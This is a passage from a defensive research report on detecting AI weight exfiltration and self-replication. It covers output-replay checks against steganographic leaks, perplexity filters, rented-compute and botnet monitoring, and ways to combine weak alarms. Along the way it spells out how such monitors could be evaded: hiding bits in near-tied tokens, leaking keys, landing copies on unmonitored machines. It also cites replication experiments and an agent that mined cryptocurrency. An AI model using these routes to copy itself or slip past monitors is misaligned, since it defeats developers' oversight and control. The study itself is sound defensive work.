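A closed cluster is easier to protect because the developer knows what should leave it. If the only permitted output is text written for customers, the monitor can look for anything that isn't normal text. A basic filter flags long strings of digits. Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposes a better filter based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. Weights written out as characters would be extremely hard to predict. Rinberg and colleagues regard both filters as simple first defences that a capable attacker can evade. An attacker can get past the first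 by turning numbers into words, and past the second by changing only words that have an equally natural alternative.

A file's content can still help investigators after a theft. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, which are patterns that a developer adds to the weights to prove later where a file came from. They found that the watermarks needed few resources and were reasonably robust. An investigator who finds an unexplained model on a rented server could use a watermark to establish whose it is, but the watermark wouldn't have triggered an alarm during the transfer.

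### Checking that outputs carry no hidden data

Steganography means hiding data inside something that looks innocent. Suppose an attacker controls the server that runs a model, and the model assigns almost equal probability to "big" and "large" as the next word. The attacker can send "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer can read the bits. Each answer looks normal, and the total volume doesn't change. The sceptical reader on LessWrong calculated that hiding 128 bytes in each of a billion sessions a month would leak a 0.64-terabyte model in five and a half months.

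Rinberg and colleagues detect data hidden in a model's answers by running some of the requests again. To choose each token, a language model calculates a probability for every candidate, and a random-number generator then picks one based on a starting number called the seed. A trusted second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer, and any difference is suspicious. Checking an answer takes less server time than writing it because the second server can process all the tokens at once. The server can also check only a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

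The replay isn't exact, however, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders. This changes the rounding and can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied candidate tokens. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this made more than one choice possible for about 2% of tokens. An attacker can hide data at these positions, among the differences caused by rounding.

The paper treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a warden. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands in for the weights, and the seed for an answer. It must write an answer from which an accomplice can recover the string. The warden checks the answer against the seed and either flags it or lets it through. The attacker wins if the answer gets through and the accomplice recovers every bit. A warden is (*α*, *ε*)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most *α* and no attacker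 wins with probability greater than 2<sup>−*n*</sup> + *ε*, where 2<sup>−*n*</sup> is the chance of guessing the string. In a version that is harder for the attacker, the accomplice doesn't know the seed.

This approach lets the defender limit the leak without predicting how the attacker will encode the data. Let *A*<sub>*t*</sub> be the set of tokens that the warden would accept at position *t*. A token from this set can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>|*A*<sub>*t*</sub>| bits, so the whole answer can carry at most

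$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

A position carries no information if the warden would accept only one token there, and at most one bit if it would accept two.

To decide what to accept, the warden has to estimate how likely an honest server with the same seed would be to produce a given token. Rinberg and colleagues give two estimators, because model-serving programs pick tokens in two main ways:

- Token-DiFR is for programs that add a seeded random number to each candidate's score and choose the highest total. The verifier recreates those random numbers and estimates the probability that rounding noise alone could have put the observed token in first place.
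- Token-IPT-DiFR is for programs that lay the candidates' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and choose the one where a seeded random number lands. The verifier centres a narrow bell curve on that number and measures how much of the curve falls within the observed token's stretch of the line.

The experiments used only Token-DiFR. The researchers tested four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chats, with each answer limited to 500 tokens. About 0.1% of the largest model's honest tokens received the worst possible score, so the researchers added a second check. They classed a low-scoring token as dangerous only if it was also outside the model's top few candidates (the top eight in the main results), and they classed the other low-scoring tokens as suspicious.

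For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could leak to under 0.5%, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing the 1-terabyte model in the example would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This is a bound on the best possible attack, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

The false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check labels dangerous, is less clear. The current version of the paper gives it as below 10<sup>−2</sup> (1 in 100) in the abstract but as 10<sup>−2</sup>% (1 in 10,000) in the list of contributions. Rinberg and colleagues probably meant the second, since their charts show the rate in percent. If errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flag at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and nearly all would at 1 in 100. The paper leaves each provider to decide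 how many flags should trigger an alarm.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. On sequences of 250 harmless answers, this rule raised a false alarm at least 98% of the time for each of the four models. That is about what a rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens would predict, because 250 answers contained between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens. The rule also missed one of the paper's attacks entirely, in which the attacker chose only among the model's top candidates. Raising an alarm at any mismatch would be no better, since 41% to 87% of harmless answers contained at least one.

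Their alternative adds up evidence across whole answers. They first measure how often harmless answers contain mismatches of different sizes, where a large mismatch is one that rounding is unlikely to explain. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1, raises it after answers with more or larger mismatches than the baseline would predict, and lowers it after the others. It raises an alarm at 200. A theorem in probability guarantees that a harmless server has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 0.5% for an error in the baseline, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1% for each monitored stream of answers. A provider that ran 1,000 such monitors should therefore expect at most ten false alarms over their whole lifetime.

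This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as when the researchers measured the baseline. A provider that updates its software weekly would have to remeasure the baseline after each update, on servers it already knows to be clean.

When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every sequence, usually within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could restrict the hidden data to near-ties. The monitor caught all such attacks on Qwen3-32B that leaked 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B that leaked 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

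At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, which even a large provider would take a very long time to generate. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still escape. If a developer keeps encrypted backups elsewhere, a leaked key may be enough to expose the whole model.

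Output verification detects a server that has tampered with the model's choice of words, but, as Rinberg and colleagues note, it doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. This gap matters particularly for replication. Suppose an AI agent used a tool to read its own weight file and wrote pieces of it into its answers. The trusted server, given the same conversation and the same seed, would produce the same pieces, and the check would pass. The developer would have to rely on the access log or the content filters to catch this.

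### Legitimate transfers that look the same

AI companies copy complete sets of weights for many ordinary reasons, and each of the benign activities below can trigger a detector that looks for a model moving to another machine.

| Legitimate activity | What the monitor sees | What separates it from an unauthorised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Backup of a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) | A full set of weights going to storage, often every few hours | A fixed schedule, a known destination and a key that only the developer holds |
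| Move between regions | A full set of weights going from one data centre to another | An approved deployment, and receiving machines that belong to the developer |
| Customer deployment | Weights going to a network that the developer doesn't run | A contract that names the recipient, and the recipient's own access records |
| Public download | A large file arriving from a model-hosting site | A published model, and a person or approved job that asked for it |

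A monitor that can read the schedules, contracts and approval systems behind the last column can close most of these alarms automatically. Suppose a developer moves full sets of weights 500 times a week, and the monitor can match 98% of the transfers to an approved job. Staff would then have ten transfers a week to investigate, which one person could do properly, instead of 500 that are nearly all harmless.

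A transfer has to match its approval in destination and size as well as time. Otherwise a copy to a new address could pass as part of the nightly backup, whether or not someone disguised it deliberately. The approval also has to come from someone other than the requester, because a developer that lets AI agents manage deployments may have let them create the tickets that the monitor relies on. Anthropic's rule that a second party must approve access to the weights would help, provided the second party isn't another copy of the same agent.

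Backups are also hard to combine with a strict volume limit. A company that saves a 1-terabyte checkpoint every hour writes 24 terabytes a day, or 2,400 times the 10-gigabyte limit. It can keep the backups inside the protected cluster, where they are harder to steal but could be lost in the same fire as the originals. Or it can exempt one route from the limit, but that route needs its own monitoring because it could carry the whole model in minutes. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among the work it still had to do.

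When another company hosts a model for customers, detecting copies of the weights falls to that company. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to keep audit logs, approve access and protect against insiders. But a developer can't directly see a further copy being made on a partner's machines, so its own monitoring can't be more reliable than the partner's records.

### Models that anyone can download

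All these methods assume that the developer wants to keep the weights private. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy, so there is no theft for a monitor to detect. Limiting egress from the developer's cluster, placing decoys among private files and checking outputs for hidden weights would all be pointless, because an agent could get the real model from a public site.

This is a severe limit because the models that have already copied their own weights in a public experiment, the Qwen models in Palisade's study, were open. The hosting site can't distinguish an AI system's download from anyone else's. Asking every user to register would help investigators trace some copies afterwards, but it wouldn't cover downloads from other sites or copies sent directly from a machine that already has the files.

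The organisation that owns the receiving machine may still notice the copy. A law firm that runs no AI models of its own has little reason to receive a 54-gigabyte weight file, and it could search its machines for files that match the fingerprints of popular open models. The search would miss the many modified versions, but it would raise few false alarms. At a university or an AI company, where people download such files every day, the same search would be almost useless, and the owner would have to look at what the machine does once the model starts running.

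## Detecting unusual acquisition of computing power

A copied model needs a processor to run. An AI system could rent one, hijack someone else's account or server, or spread to privately owned devices such as TV boxes. A cloud provider has records of a rental, and the owner of a hijacked account or server can see the extra load or the bill, but the owner of a TV box rarely has any records.

### Renting a machine

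A cloud provider collects information about a customer at every stage of a rental. At sign-up it gets a name, a payment method and an internet address. When the customer places an order, it learns how many machines they want, of what type and for how long. While the job runs, the provider measures the machines' energy use and the traffic into, out of and between them so that it can maintain its equipment. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that some providers also record how busy each processor and its memory are. Providers do not collect the customer's code or data, since that would violate the customer's privacy.

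If an AI system rented one GPU to run a 27-billion-parameter model, the provider's records would show a new account, a 54-gigabyte download in the first hour and then a fairly steady load. A start-up's account looks much the same in its first week. Running models is one of the main reasons people rent data-centre GPUs, so a detector that compares this account with others is unlikely to flag it.

Account sign-ups may be more revealing. A stolen card, or ten accounts opened from one address within an hour, suggests fraud, which providers already look for because it costs them money. These checks would miss an AI system that paid with money it had earned or that a person had given it.

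Identity checks could make it harder for an AI system to rent computing power and easier to trace any rental. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify their customers and keep details such as billing addresses and device identifiers, but legal requirements are less consistent than that suggests. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. The European Union's AI Act places its duties mainly on companies that develop or deploy AI systems, not on those that rent out computers. Anyone relying on identity checks therefore needs to know what each provider asks for.

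It is also unclear how long such checks will stop AI systems. In early 2025, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* study tested five frontier models on 86 tasks. The models could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. In its later trends report, the institute found that models did well at obtaining computing power but worse at setting up a copy on it and keeping the copy running. Current models are probably better at all of this. An agent could also get around the check by asking a person to open the account. The provider would then have a real person to contact if something went wrong, but no sign that an AI system was using the machine.

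### Workloads split between accounts

An AI system could avoid attention by spreading its work over many small rentals of computing power. Seferis and Fist studied a similar problem, in which a developer splits a large training run into smaller jobs to stay below a reporting threshold. They call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer so that the bank doesn't report it.

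In their method, the provider first sorts each job by three measurements: the total number of operations the rented hardware could perform in the time booked, the number per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, as does any job that the customer declares to be training. A job that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training, and the provider ignores the rest. For the total, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

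The provider then adds up each customer's remaining jobs, first those that ran one after another, then those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and finally both kinds together. Someone inspects the customer if the combined total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that speed takes roughly 800 to 1,100 data-centre GPUs, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

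The argument for this method is that disguising a job can add operations but can't remove any. A customer can split up a training job, or generate fake traffic so that it looks like an AI service answering its users, but the training still needs the same number of operations. Seferis and Fist found one way a developer could defeat the method, which is to train the parts of a model almost independently so that the jobs exchange hardly any data.

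The paper bases these conclusions on hypothetical scenarios and did not test the method on real jobs, so the method's detection and false-positive rates have not been measured. The paper prefers false alarms to misses, and suggests this is practical because only a few companies have the money to train a frontier model, which keeps the number of inspections small.

That reasoning doesn't apply to replication, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A single GPU of this kind would need about 32 years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and it runs at roughly a thousandth of the speed threshold. A provider could lower the thresholds to one GPU, but it would then flag everyone who rents one. The method also assumes that the customer is in a hurry. A company that takes four years to train a model falls behind its competitors, but a copy of an AI system can still function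 at half speed. Once the weights have arrived, the copies also needn't exchange any data, and the method fails when machines don't exchange data.

Linking jobs is more useful. If one customer's machine sends 54 gigabytes to a machine on a new account, and a GPU on that account starts work within the hour, a provider can examine the two accounts together even though neither looks unusual alone. Providers can only link jobs across companies if they share records. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using anonymous customer identifiers, and they assume that fewer than ten providers could host frontier training. But many more companies rent out single GPUs, and the chain of copies in Palisade's experiment ran on machines from three such companies.

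### Hijacked servers and the precedent of mining

Criminals have hijacked servers for years to mine cryptocurrency, which earns coins by performing huge numbers of calculations. An AI system that hijacked a server to run a copy of itself would also use processing power that someone else pays for, so mining detectors are the closest precedent for detecting such copies. At least one AI agent, linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, has itself mined cryptocurrency during its training.

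Detectors that look for mining by watching programs as they run most often use processor load as a signal, as Tekiner, Acar and colleagues (2021) found in *SoK: Cryptojacking Malware*, a survey of the field. Other detectors add memory activity, the rate of network traffic, or the sizes and timing of network packets. Tekiner and colleagues caution that load alone may produce many false positives, because online games and graphics rendering also use the processor heavily.

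A detector that relies on load needs a threshold, and a miner can run below it. One published method flags any process that uses more than 10% of the processor. *CryptoGuard* (2025) compared this method with newer detectors on Linux cloud machines and reports that, even with such a low threshold, the method's best detection rate was 81.2%, on a common family of mining programs, XMRig. On a busy server, it would presumably flag a lot of ordinary software too. The CryptoGuard detector tracks the requests that programs make to the operating system, and it was better at detecting miners that deliberately limited their load. But it needs access to the machine's operating system, which the owner has and a cloud provider often lacks.

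False-positive rates are harder to find. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018), a study of websites that mine on their visitors' computers, gives no proper rate for its detector because measuring one would have required a collection of real websites that were harmless but so badly written that they strained the processor, and no such collection existed. The researchers instead inspected samples of the flagged scripts by hand and confirmed that these were miners. Cloud companies run mining detectors in production but do not seem to have published the detectors' error rates. A buyer can therefore use mining research to decide which signals to record, but not to estimate how precise a detector will be.

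Running a model also differs from mining in ways that mostly make detection harder.

| | Illicit mining | An unauthorised copy of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Processor load | High and constant, unless the miner limits it | Rises and falls with the work; may be idle for hours |
| Memory | Often modest | At least the size of the weights, from the moment the model loads |
| Network traffic | Small, regular messages, usually to a mining pool | One large download, then ordinary web requests |
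| Software | A few well-known mining programs | The same model servers that legitimate users run |
| Legitimate reasons | Rare on a company's servers | Very common wherever people use AI |

The last two rows matter most. A security team that finds XMRig on a company server can be fairly sure something is wrong, but if it finds a program that serves a language model, an engineer probably installed it. Memory use is the one signal that helps the defender, because a loaded model occupies many gigabytes even when it is idle. But this helps only on machines where nobody is expected to run AI software.

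### Spending alerts

A hijacked cloud account often produces a bill, which the owner may notice before anyone notices the intruder. A small software company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026, someone used its stolen Google Cloud key to run up about $82,300 in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). At that rate, an alert set at $360, twice the normal monthly bill, would have gone off after about 13 minutes if the billing figures were live. If they lagged by six hours, the company would have owed about $10,000 by the time the alert went off.

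METR had a similar theft in March 2026 and took much longer to spot it (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented machine behind a login page. A flaw in the app silently switched the login off. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for the API key it used to call an AI company's models, and added their own login key so they could return. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

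That averages less than $30,000 a day, less than the thief in Mexico spent. But METR runs large evaluations and was accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages. Not everyone using its usage dashboard could see when the AI company was rejecting requests for exceeding the rate limit. The credits were free, so there was no bill to question, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. It has since added spending alerts to keys where it can, begun monitoring keys for unusual use, and worked to remove alerts that were mostly noise.

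The two cases differ mainly in their baseline. An organisation that already spends heavily should set alerts for each key or project, because a sum too small to notice in the total may be very large for one researcher's experiments. This produces more false alarms, since spending on a single project varies proportionally more than the organisation's total, but the key's owner can usually explain a spike in a minute.

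Running a copy of a model would cost far less than either theft. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, one data-centre GPU costs $60 a day. That is ten times the Mexican company's normal daily spending on AI, so a sensible spending alert would catch it there. At METR or a large university, it would probably pass as somebody's experiment. A spending alert would also miss a copy running on a hijacked server that the organisation owns, because the only extra cost would be electricity.

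Spending alerts are better suited to agents that copy only their text files, because each copy sends requests to the outside model that add to someone's usage. The company that serves the model may notice the increase first, though in METR's case, METR recognised the problem and told the AI company.

### Small devices in private homes

In experiments published for Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman used cheap household devices or imitations of them. They tested separately whether such hardware can run a useful model, whether a small model can install another on unfamiliar hardware, and whether a worm can spread from device to device.

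The hardware test used 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so each ran part of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, which an agent could easily use up on one modest task. Models that fit on a single cheap device are much weaker. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model given control of three household devices tried to turn on a garage light that was not on its list and did not exist.

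The installation test went better, with a 9-billion-parameter model setting up a working language model on 8 of 9 types of hardware. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives more detail. The installer, Qwen3.5-9B, was installing Llama 3.1 8B, a different small model. When new attempts could read notes left by earlier ones, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later generations. Letting Qwen consult Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because Qwen couldn't come up with useful questions.

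To test spreading, the researchers connected eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and planted a worm on one. They left every machine's debug port, which lets a developer control an Android device remotely, open without a password. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller open models managed individual steps but couldn't complete the sequence.

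Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who objected that the researchers launched the worm with their own software, told it to spread, and left the machines unlocked. Zhou and Freeman accept that the open port makes their results an upper bound. The setting is partly realistic, though, because some cheap Android boxes ship with this port open.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) raises a more serious objection, which is that the model in control ran elsewhere. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a TV box, and it directed the spread from outside. The model it installed on each device was again Llama 3.1 8B, which probably could not have continued the spread alone.

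Zhou and Freeman write that a replicator on small devices would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off". The worm they tested did have such a point, the servers that ran GLM-5.2. Their conclusion is about a future small model that can run entirely on the devices, and they estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double in number. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

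### What a network operator could see

Cloud providers would have no record of an AI system spreading through home devices, because it wouldn't be renting anything from them. The owner of an infected TV box might notice that films stutter. The remaining observer is the internet provider, which can see how much data a household sends, when, and to which addresses.

Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices under one controller, show both the value and the limits of that view. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over several hundred thousand cameras, routers and video recorders by trying factory passwords. Researchers could follow its growth because infected devices probed random internet addresses, including many unused ones that legitimate programs have no reason to contact. But this visibility has not stopped botnets from growing. A later one, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices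 at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of the Gemma model, Kimwolf could have supported about 133,000 copies. At the measured speed, they would have produced about 52,000 tokens a second together. A replicator that started on one device and doubled every three days would take about two months to infect as many devices as Kimwolf did, which leaves time to respond if someone notices early.

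A TV box that streams high-definition films can download several gigabytes in an evening, which is the size of even a heavily compressed small model. 华尔街见闻 is therefore too optimistic about downloads when it reports that a network operator could easily spot a TV box that suddenly moved that much data. Uploads are a better signal, because a TV box has little reason to send 5 gigabytes to another home, which would take over half an hour on a connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. But the internet provider normally sees only the household's combined traffic, so it can't easily tell the TV box from a laptop backing up photographs. It also can't see a copy moving between two devices in the same home, and a new copy that fetches its weights from a public site makes no large upload.

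False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose an internet provider has 10 million households and flags every one that uploads more than 4 gigabytes to another home in a day. Suppose one in a thousand does so for harmless reasons, and every infected household sends out one copy every three days. These figures are invented to illustrate how the alarm's value changes as an outbreak grows.

| Infected households | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
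|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 333 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 33,333 | 9,900 | 77% |

With 1,000 infected households, the total rises by only 3%, which looks like an ordinary busy day. With 10,000, it rises by a third, and someone would probably investigate. The operator would therefore do better to watch the total for a sustained rise than to call individual households. If the number of infected households doubles every three days, it grows from 1,000 to 10,000 in about ten days.

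A model split across several homes would leave another trace, because each device has to pass its intermediate results to the next one to produce each token. For a model of this size, those results are a few thousand numbers, so at 0.39 tokens a second the traffic would be only a few kilobytes a second. That is far too little to notice, but a steady exchange among the same unrelated homes day and night is less common. Online games and file-sharing programs also connect homes directly, so an operator would have to measure how often those programs produce the same pattern before relying on it for detection.

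### Gaps in coverage

Monitoring can miss even rented machines, because some marketplaces let private owners rent out their GPUs without asking who the customer is. On Akash, a decentralised marketplace, a customer can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet without giving the machine's owner a name. Such a marketplace could still check whether dozens of new wallets are starting the same software, and it could limit how much a new wallet may rent. Payments on a public blockchain also leave a permanent record that investigators can trace later. But neither owners nor customers have much reason to want monitoring, since owners earn money from every hour they rent out and customers may have chosen the marketplace for its privacy.

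A monitor's overall detection rate is its detection rate on the machines it covers multiplied by the share of copies that land on those machines. If it covers 60% of usable machines, detects 90% of the copies there, and copies land at random, its overall rate is 54%. Raising the detection rate on covered machines to 99% would lift the overall rate only to 59%, whereas extending coverage to 80% would lift it to 72%.

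An AI system may not place its copies at random. If it looked for the cheapest machines from providers that ask the fewest questions, it would end up in the part the monitor doesn't cover, even without trying to avoid detection. A system that was trying to avoid detection could go there every time. The next table shows the effect, assuming the monitor's chance of missing each copy is independent of the others.

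| Share of copies on monitored machines | Chance of detecting one copy | Chance of at least one alarm in three copies | Chance of at least one alarm in five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 18% | 45% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, a system that keeps copying itself will probably trigger an alarm before long, but an alarm on one copy doesn't reveal where the others are. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a system that has successfully copied itself to a provider with no monitor may well make its next copy there too.

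The share of usable machines that monitors cover also depends on the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters needs several data-centre GPUs, which a limited number of companies own, so monitors at those companies could cover most of the machines able to run it. A model that fits on a gaming computer could run on hundreds of millions of machines, almost none of which are monitored. An operator that claims 60% coverage should therefore state the model size that figure applies to.

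Partial coverage can still stop an outbreak if defenders remove each detected copy before it makes others. Suppose each copy makes two more unless defenders remove it first. If they catch 54% of the copies in time, each generation is 0.92 times the size of the previous one, and the outbreak slowly dies out. If they catch only 18%, each generation is 1.64 times the size of the previous one, and after ten generations there are more than a hundred times as many copies as at the start.

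## Combining weak signals into one alarm

A large transfer, a newly rented machine and a busy GPU each have innocent explanations, but far fewer events show all three. A monitor can therefore reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when several detectors fire. Suppose two detectors each have a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and that they are independent, meaning that one firing doesn't change the chance that the other fires, either among real cases or among harmless events. Both then fire on 81% of real cases and on 1 in a million harmless events. At the hypothetical provider with a million jobs a day, requiring both would cut false alarms from 1,000 a day to one.

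False alarms from the two detectors are rarely independent, because one legitimate activity can set off both. A company that moves its service to another data centre makes a large transfer and rents new machines for the same reason. Suppose one in five of the legitimate migrations that set off the first detector also set off the second. Both then fire on 1 in 5,000 harmless events, which gives the provider 200 false alarms a day. The second detector has cut false alarms fivefold instead of a thousandfold. A provider should therefore run both detectors on its own traffic and count how often they fire together. One day of data would be enough to distinguish one joint alarm a day from 200.

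Requiring both alarms also wastes information, because a case that sets off one detector counts the same as a case that sets off neither. The alternative is to multiply odds. If *R* stands for a real case, *H* for a harmless event, and *a* and *b* for the two alarms, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid a,b)}{P(H \mid a,b)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(a \mid R)}{P(a \mid H)} \times \frac{P(b \mid a,R)}{P(b \mid a,H)}$$

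The last two fractions are likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more common an observation is in real cases than in harmless events. The first alarm has a ratio of 90% to 0.1%, or 900. The second also has a ratio of 900 if the detectors are independent, but only 4.5 (90% to 20%) in the migration example. If one job in 365 million is a real case, two independent alarms raise the odds to about 1 in 450, but the two dependent alarms raise them only to about 1 in 90,000.

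Even a very poor detector can be useful in combination with others. An alarm from a detector that fires on 80% of real cases and 20% of harmless events multiplies the odds of a real case by only four, but five independent alarms of this quality would multiply them by about a thousand.

### Sequential testing for worms

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves between machines. Many find new victims by trying random addresses, as the Mirai botnet did. Most of these attempts fail, whereas ordinary users mostly connect to machines that exist. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) introduced a detector based on this difference, called threshold random walk. It is a sequential test, which weighs each piece of evidence as it arrives and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

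The test assumes that 80% of a normal host's connections to new addresses succeed, compared with 20% of a scanning host's (a host is any machine on a network). A scanner's connections are therefore four times as likely to fail. The test keeps a likelihood ratio for each host, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by four after each failure and divides it by four after each success. Jung and colleagues wanted to catch at least 99% of scanners and flag at most 1% of normal hosts, so they set the alarm threshold at 99% divided by 1%, or 99. Three failures in a row raise the ratio to 64, and a fourth raises it to 256, which passes the threshold. Four successes in a row clear the host.

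The threshold limits false alarms because a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a normal host to produce any run of results that reaches it. A normal host is therefore at most 1/99 as likely as a scanner to set off the alarm. With these numbers, the ratio is 256 when it first passes the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is about 0.4% if the assumptions hold.

Jung and colleagues tried the test on a day of connection records from each of two research laboratories. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had about 6,000 machines, it caught 13,867 of 14,103 scanning hosts (98%) and wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless ones (1.2%). Twenty-nine of those 33 were web crawlers, which follow links automatically, or proxies, which forward other people's requests. At the second, much smaller laboratory, it caught 286 of 294 scanners and flagged none of the 96 harmless hosts.

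They also compared it with two detectors that counted connections, leaving out known worms and hosts that tried blocked services. Snort flagged any host that contacted five addresses within a minute, and Bro flagged hosts after 20 addresses, counting only failures for common services. These are the results at the Berkeley laboratory:

| Detector | Detection rate | Precision | Average addresses contacted before the alarm |
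|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | 96% | 96% | 4 |
| Bro | 15% | 100% | 21 |
| Snort | 13% | 62% | 14 |

Comparing detection rates on all 813 scanners is unfair to Bro and Snort. Jung and colleagues labeled 692 of them scanners because more than 80% of the machines they tried had not accepted a connection, which is almost exactly what threshold random walk tests for. They called their own reasoning "nearly circular". The 121 scanners that Bro had identified allow a better comparison. Threshold random walk found all of them, and needed about a fifth as many connections as Bro.

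The high precision also depended on the base rate. About 83% of the Berkeley hosts that contacted enough addresses to be tested were scanners. If only one in a thousand had been a scanner, the same detection and false-positive rates would have given a precision of about 8%.

Dependence is also a problem here, because harmless failures come in runs. Suppose a normal host's connections usually fail 20% of the time, but fail 80% of the time immediately after another failure. The chance that its first four connections all fail is then about 10%, compared with 0.16% if failures were independent. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) re-examined the method because machines and services on many networks now come and go. In a cloud where machines last for hours, a legitimate program will often try an address that worked yesterday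 but no longer does.

The original test stops watching a host once it has cleared it, which is no use for a machine that becomes infected later. If the test simply kept running, months of successful connections would outweigh the first signs of infection. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, solved this by never letting the ratio fall below 1:

$$\Lambda_n = \max(1,\ \Lambda_{n-1}\,\varphi_n)$$

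Here Λ<sub>*n*</sub> is the ratio after *n* connections and φ<sub>*n*</sub> is the likelihood ratio of the latest one. With their settings, each failure triples the ratio, and the alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 19,800, which takes ten failures in a row. A replication monitor needs the same rule, because an AI system that takes over an old account also inherits its record of good behaviour.

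On records from an internet provider, Schechter and colleagues' test raised 34 alarms and found 11 of 12 infected machines. Seventeen of the 23 false alarms came from file-sharing programs, which contact many machines that have gone offline. Three more came from an outage at one distant network that made many connections fail at once, and the last three probably came from mail servers retrying addresses that had been unreachable.

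Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008) applied sequential testing to the rate at which a machine contacts new addresses in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*. This helps detect worms that spread quickly. An AI system that copies itself once an hour to an address it already knows would probably not trigger any of these tests. Palisade's agents probably wouldn't have either, because their prompt named the next machine.

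### The same content on many machines

Another kind of worm detector counted how often the same string of data crossed the network, and how many different senders and receivers it had. Repetition alone is a poor signal, because a mail program sends the same user name every time it checks for messages. Combining repetition with the number of senders and receivers works much better. On a university network of about 5,000 machines, more than 1,000 strings had at least two senders and two receivers within ten minutes. Only five or six had more than 30 of each, and two of those were live worms.

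With the stricter threshold, the detector took up to five seconds to detect Slammer, a very fast worm, instead of one. In more than eight months of operation, it caught every outbreak reported on public security mailing lists, but the number of unreported outbreaks is unknown. Most of its false alarms came from standard phrases in web and email traffic, which the operators could add to a list of exceptions.

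The hardest false alarms to remove came from BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. A popular file spreads from many machines to many others, as a worm does. A popular open model can spread the same way.

Most transfers are encrypted, so a replication monitor would have to compare their sizes instead of their content. In the Palisade chain, a provider could have noticed that roughly 54 gigabytes arrived at a rented machine and about the same amount left it later.

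### Following a copy from one machine to the next

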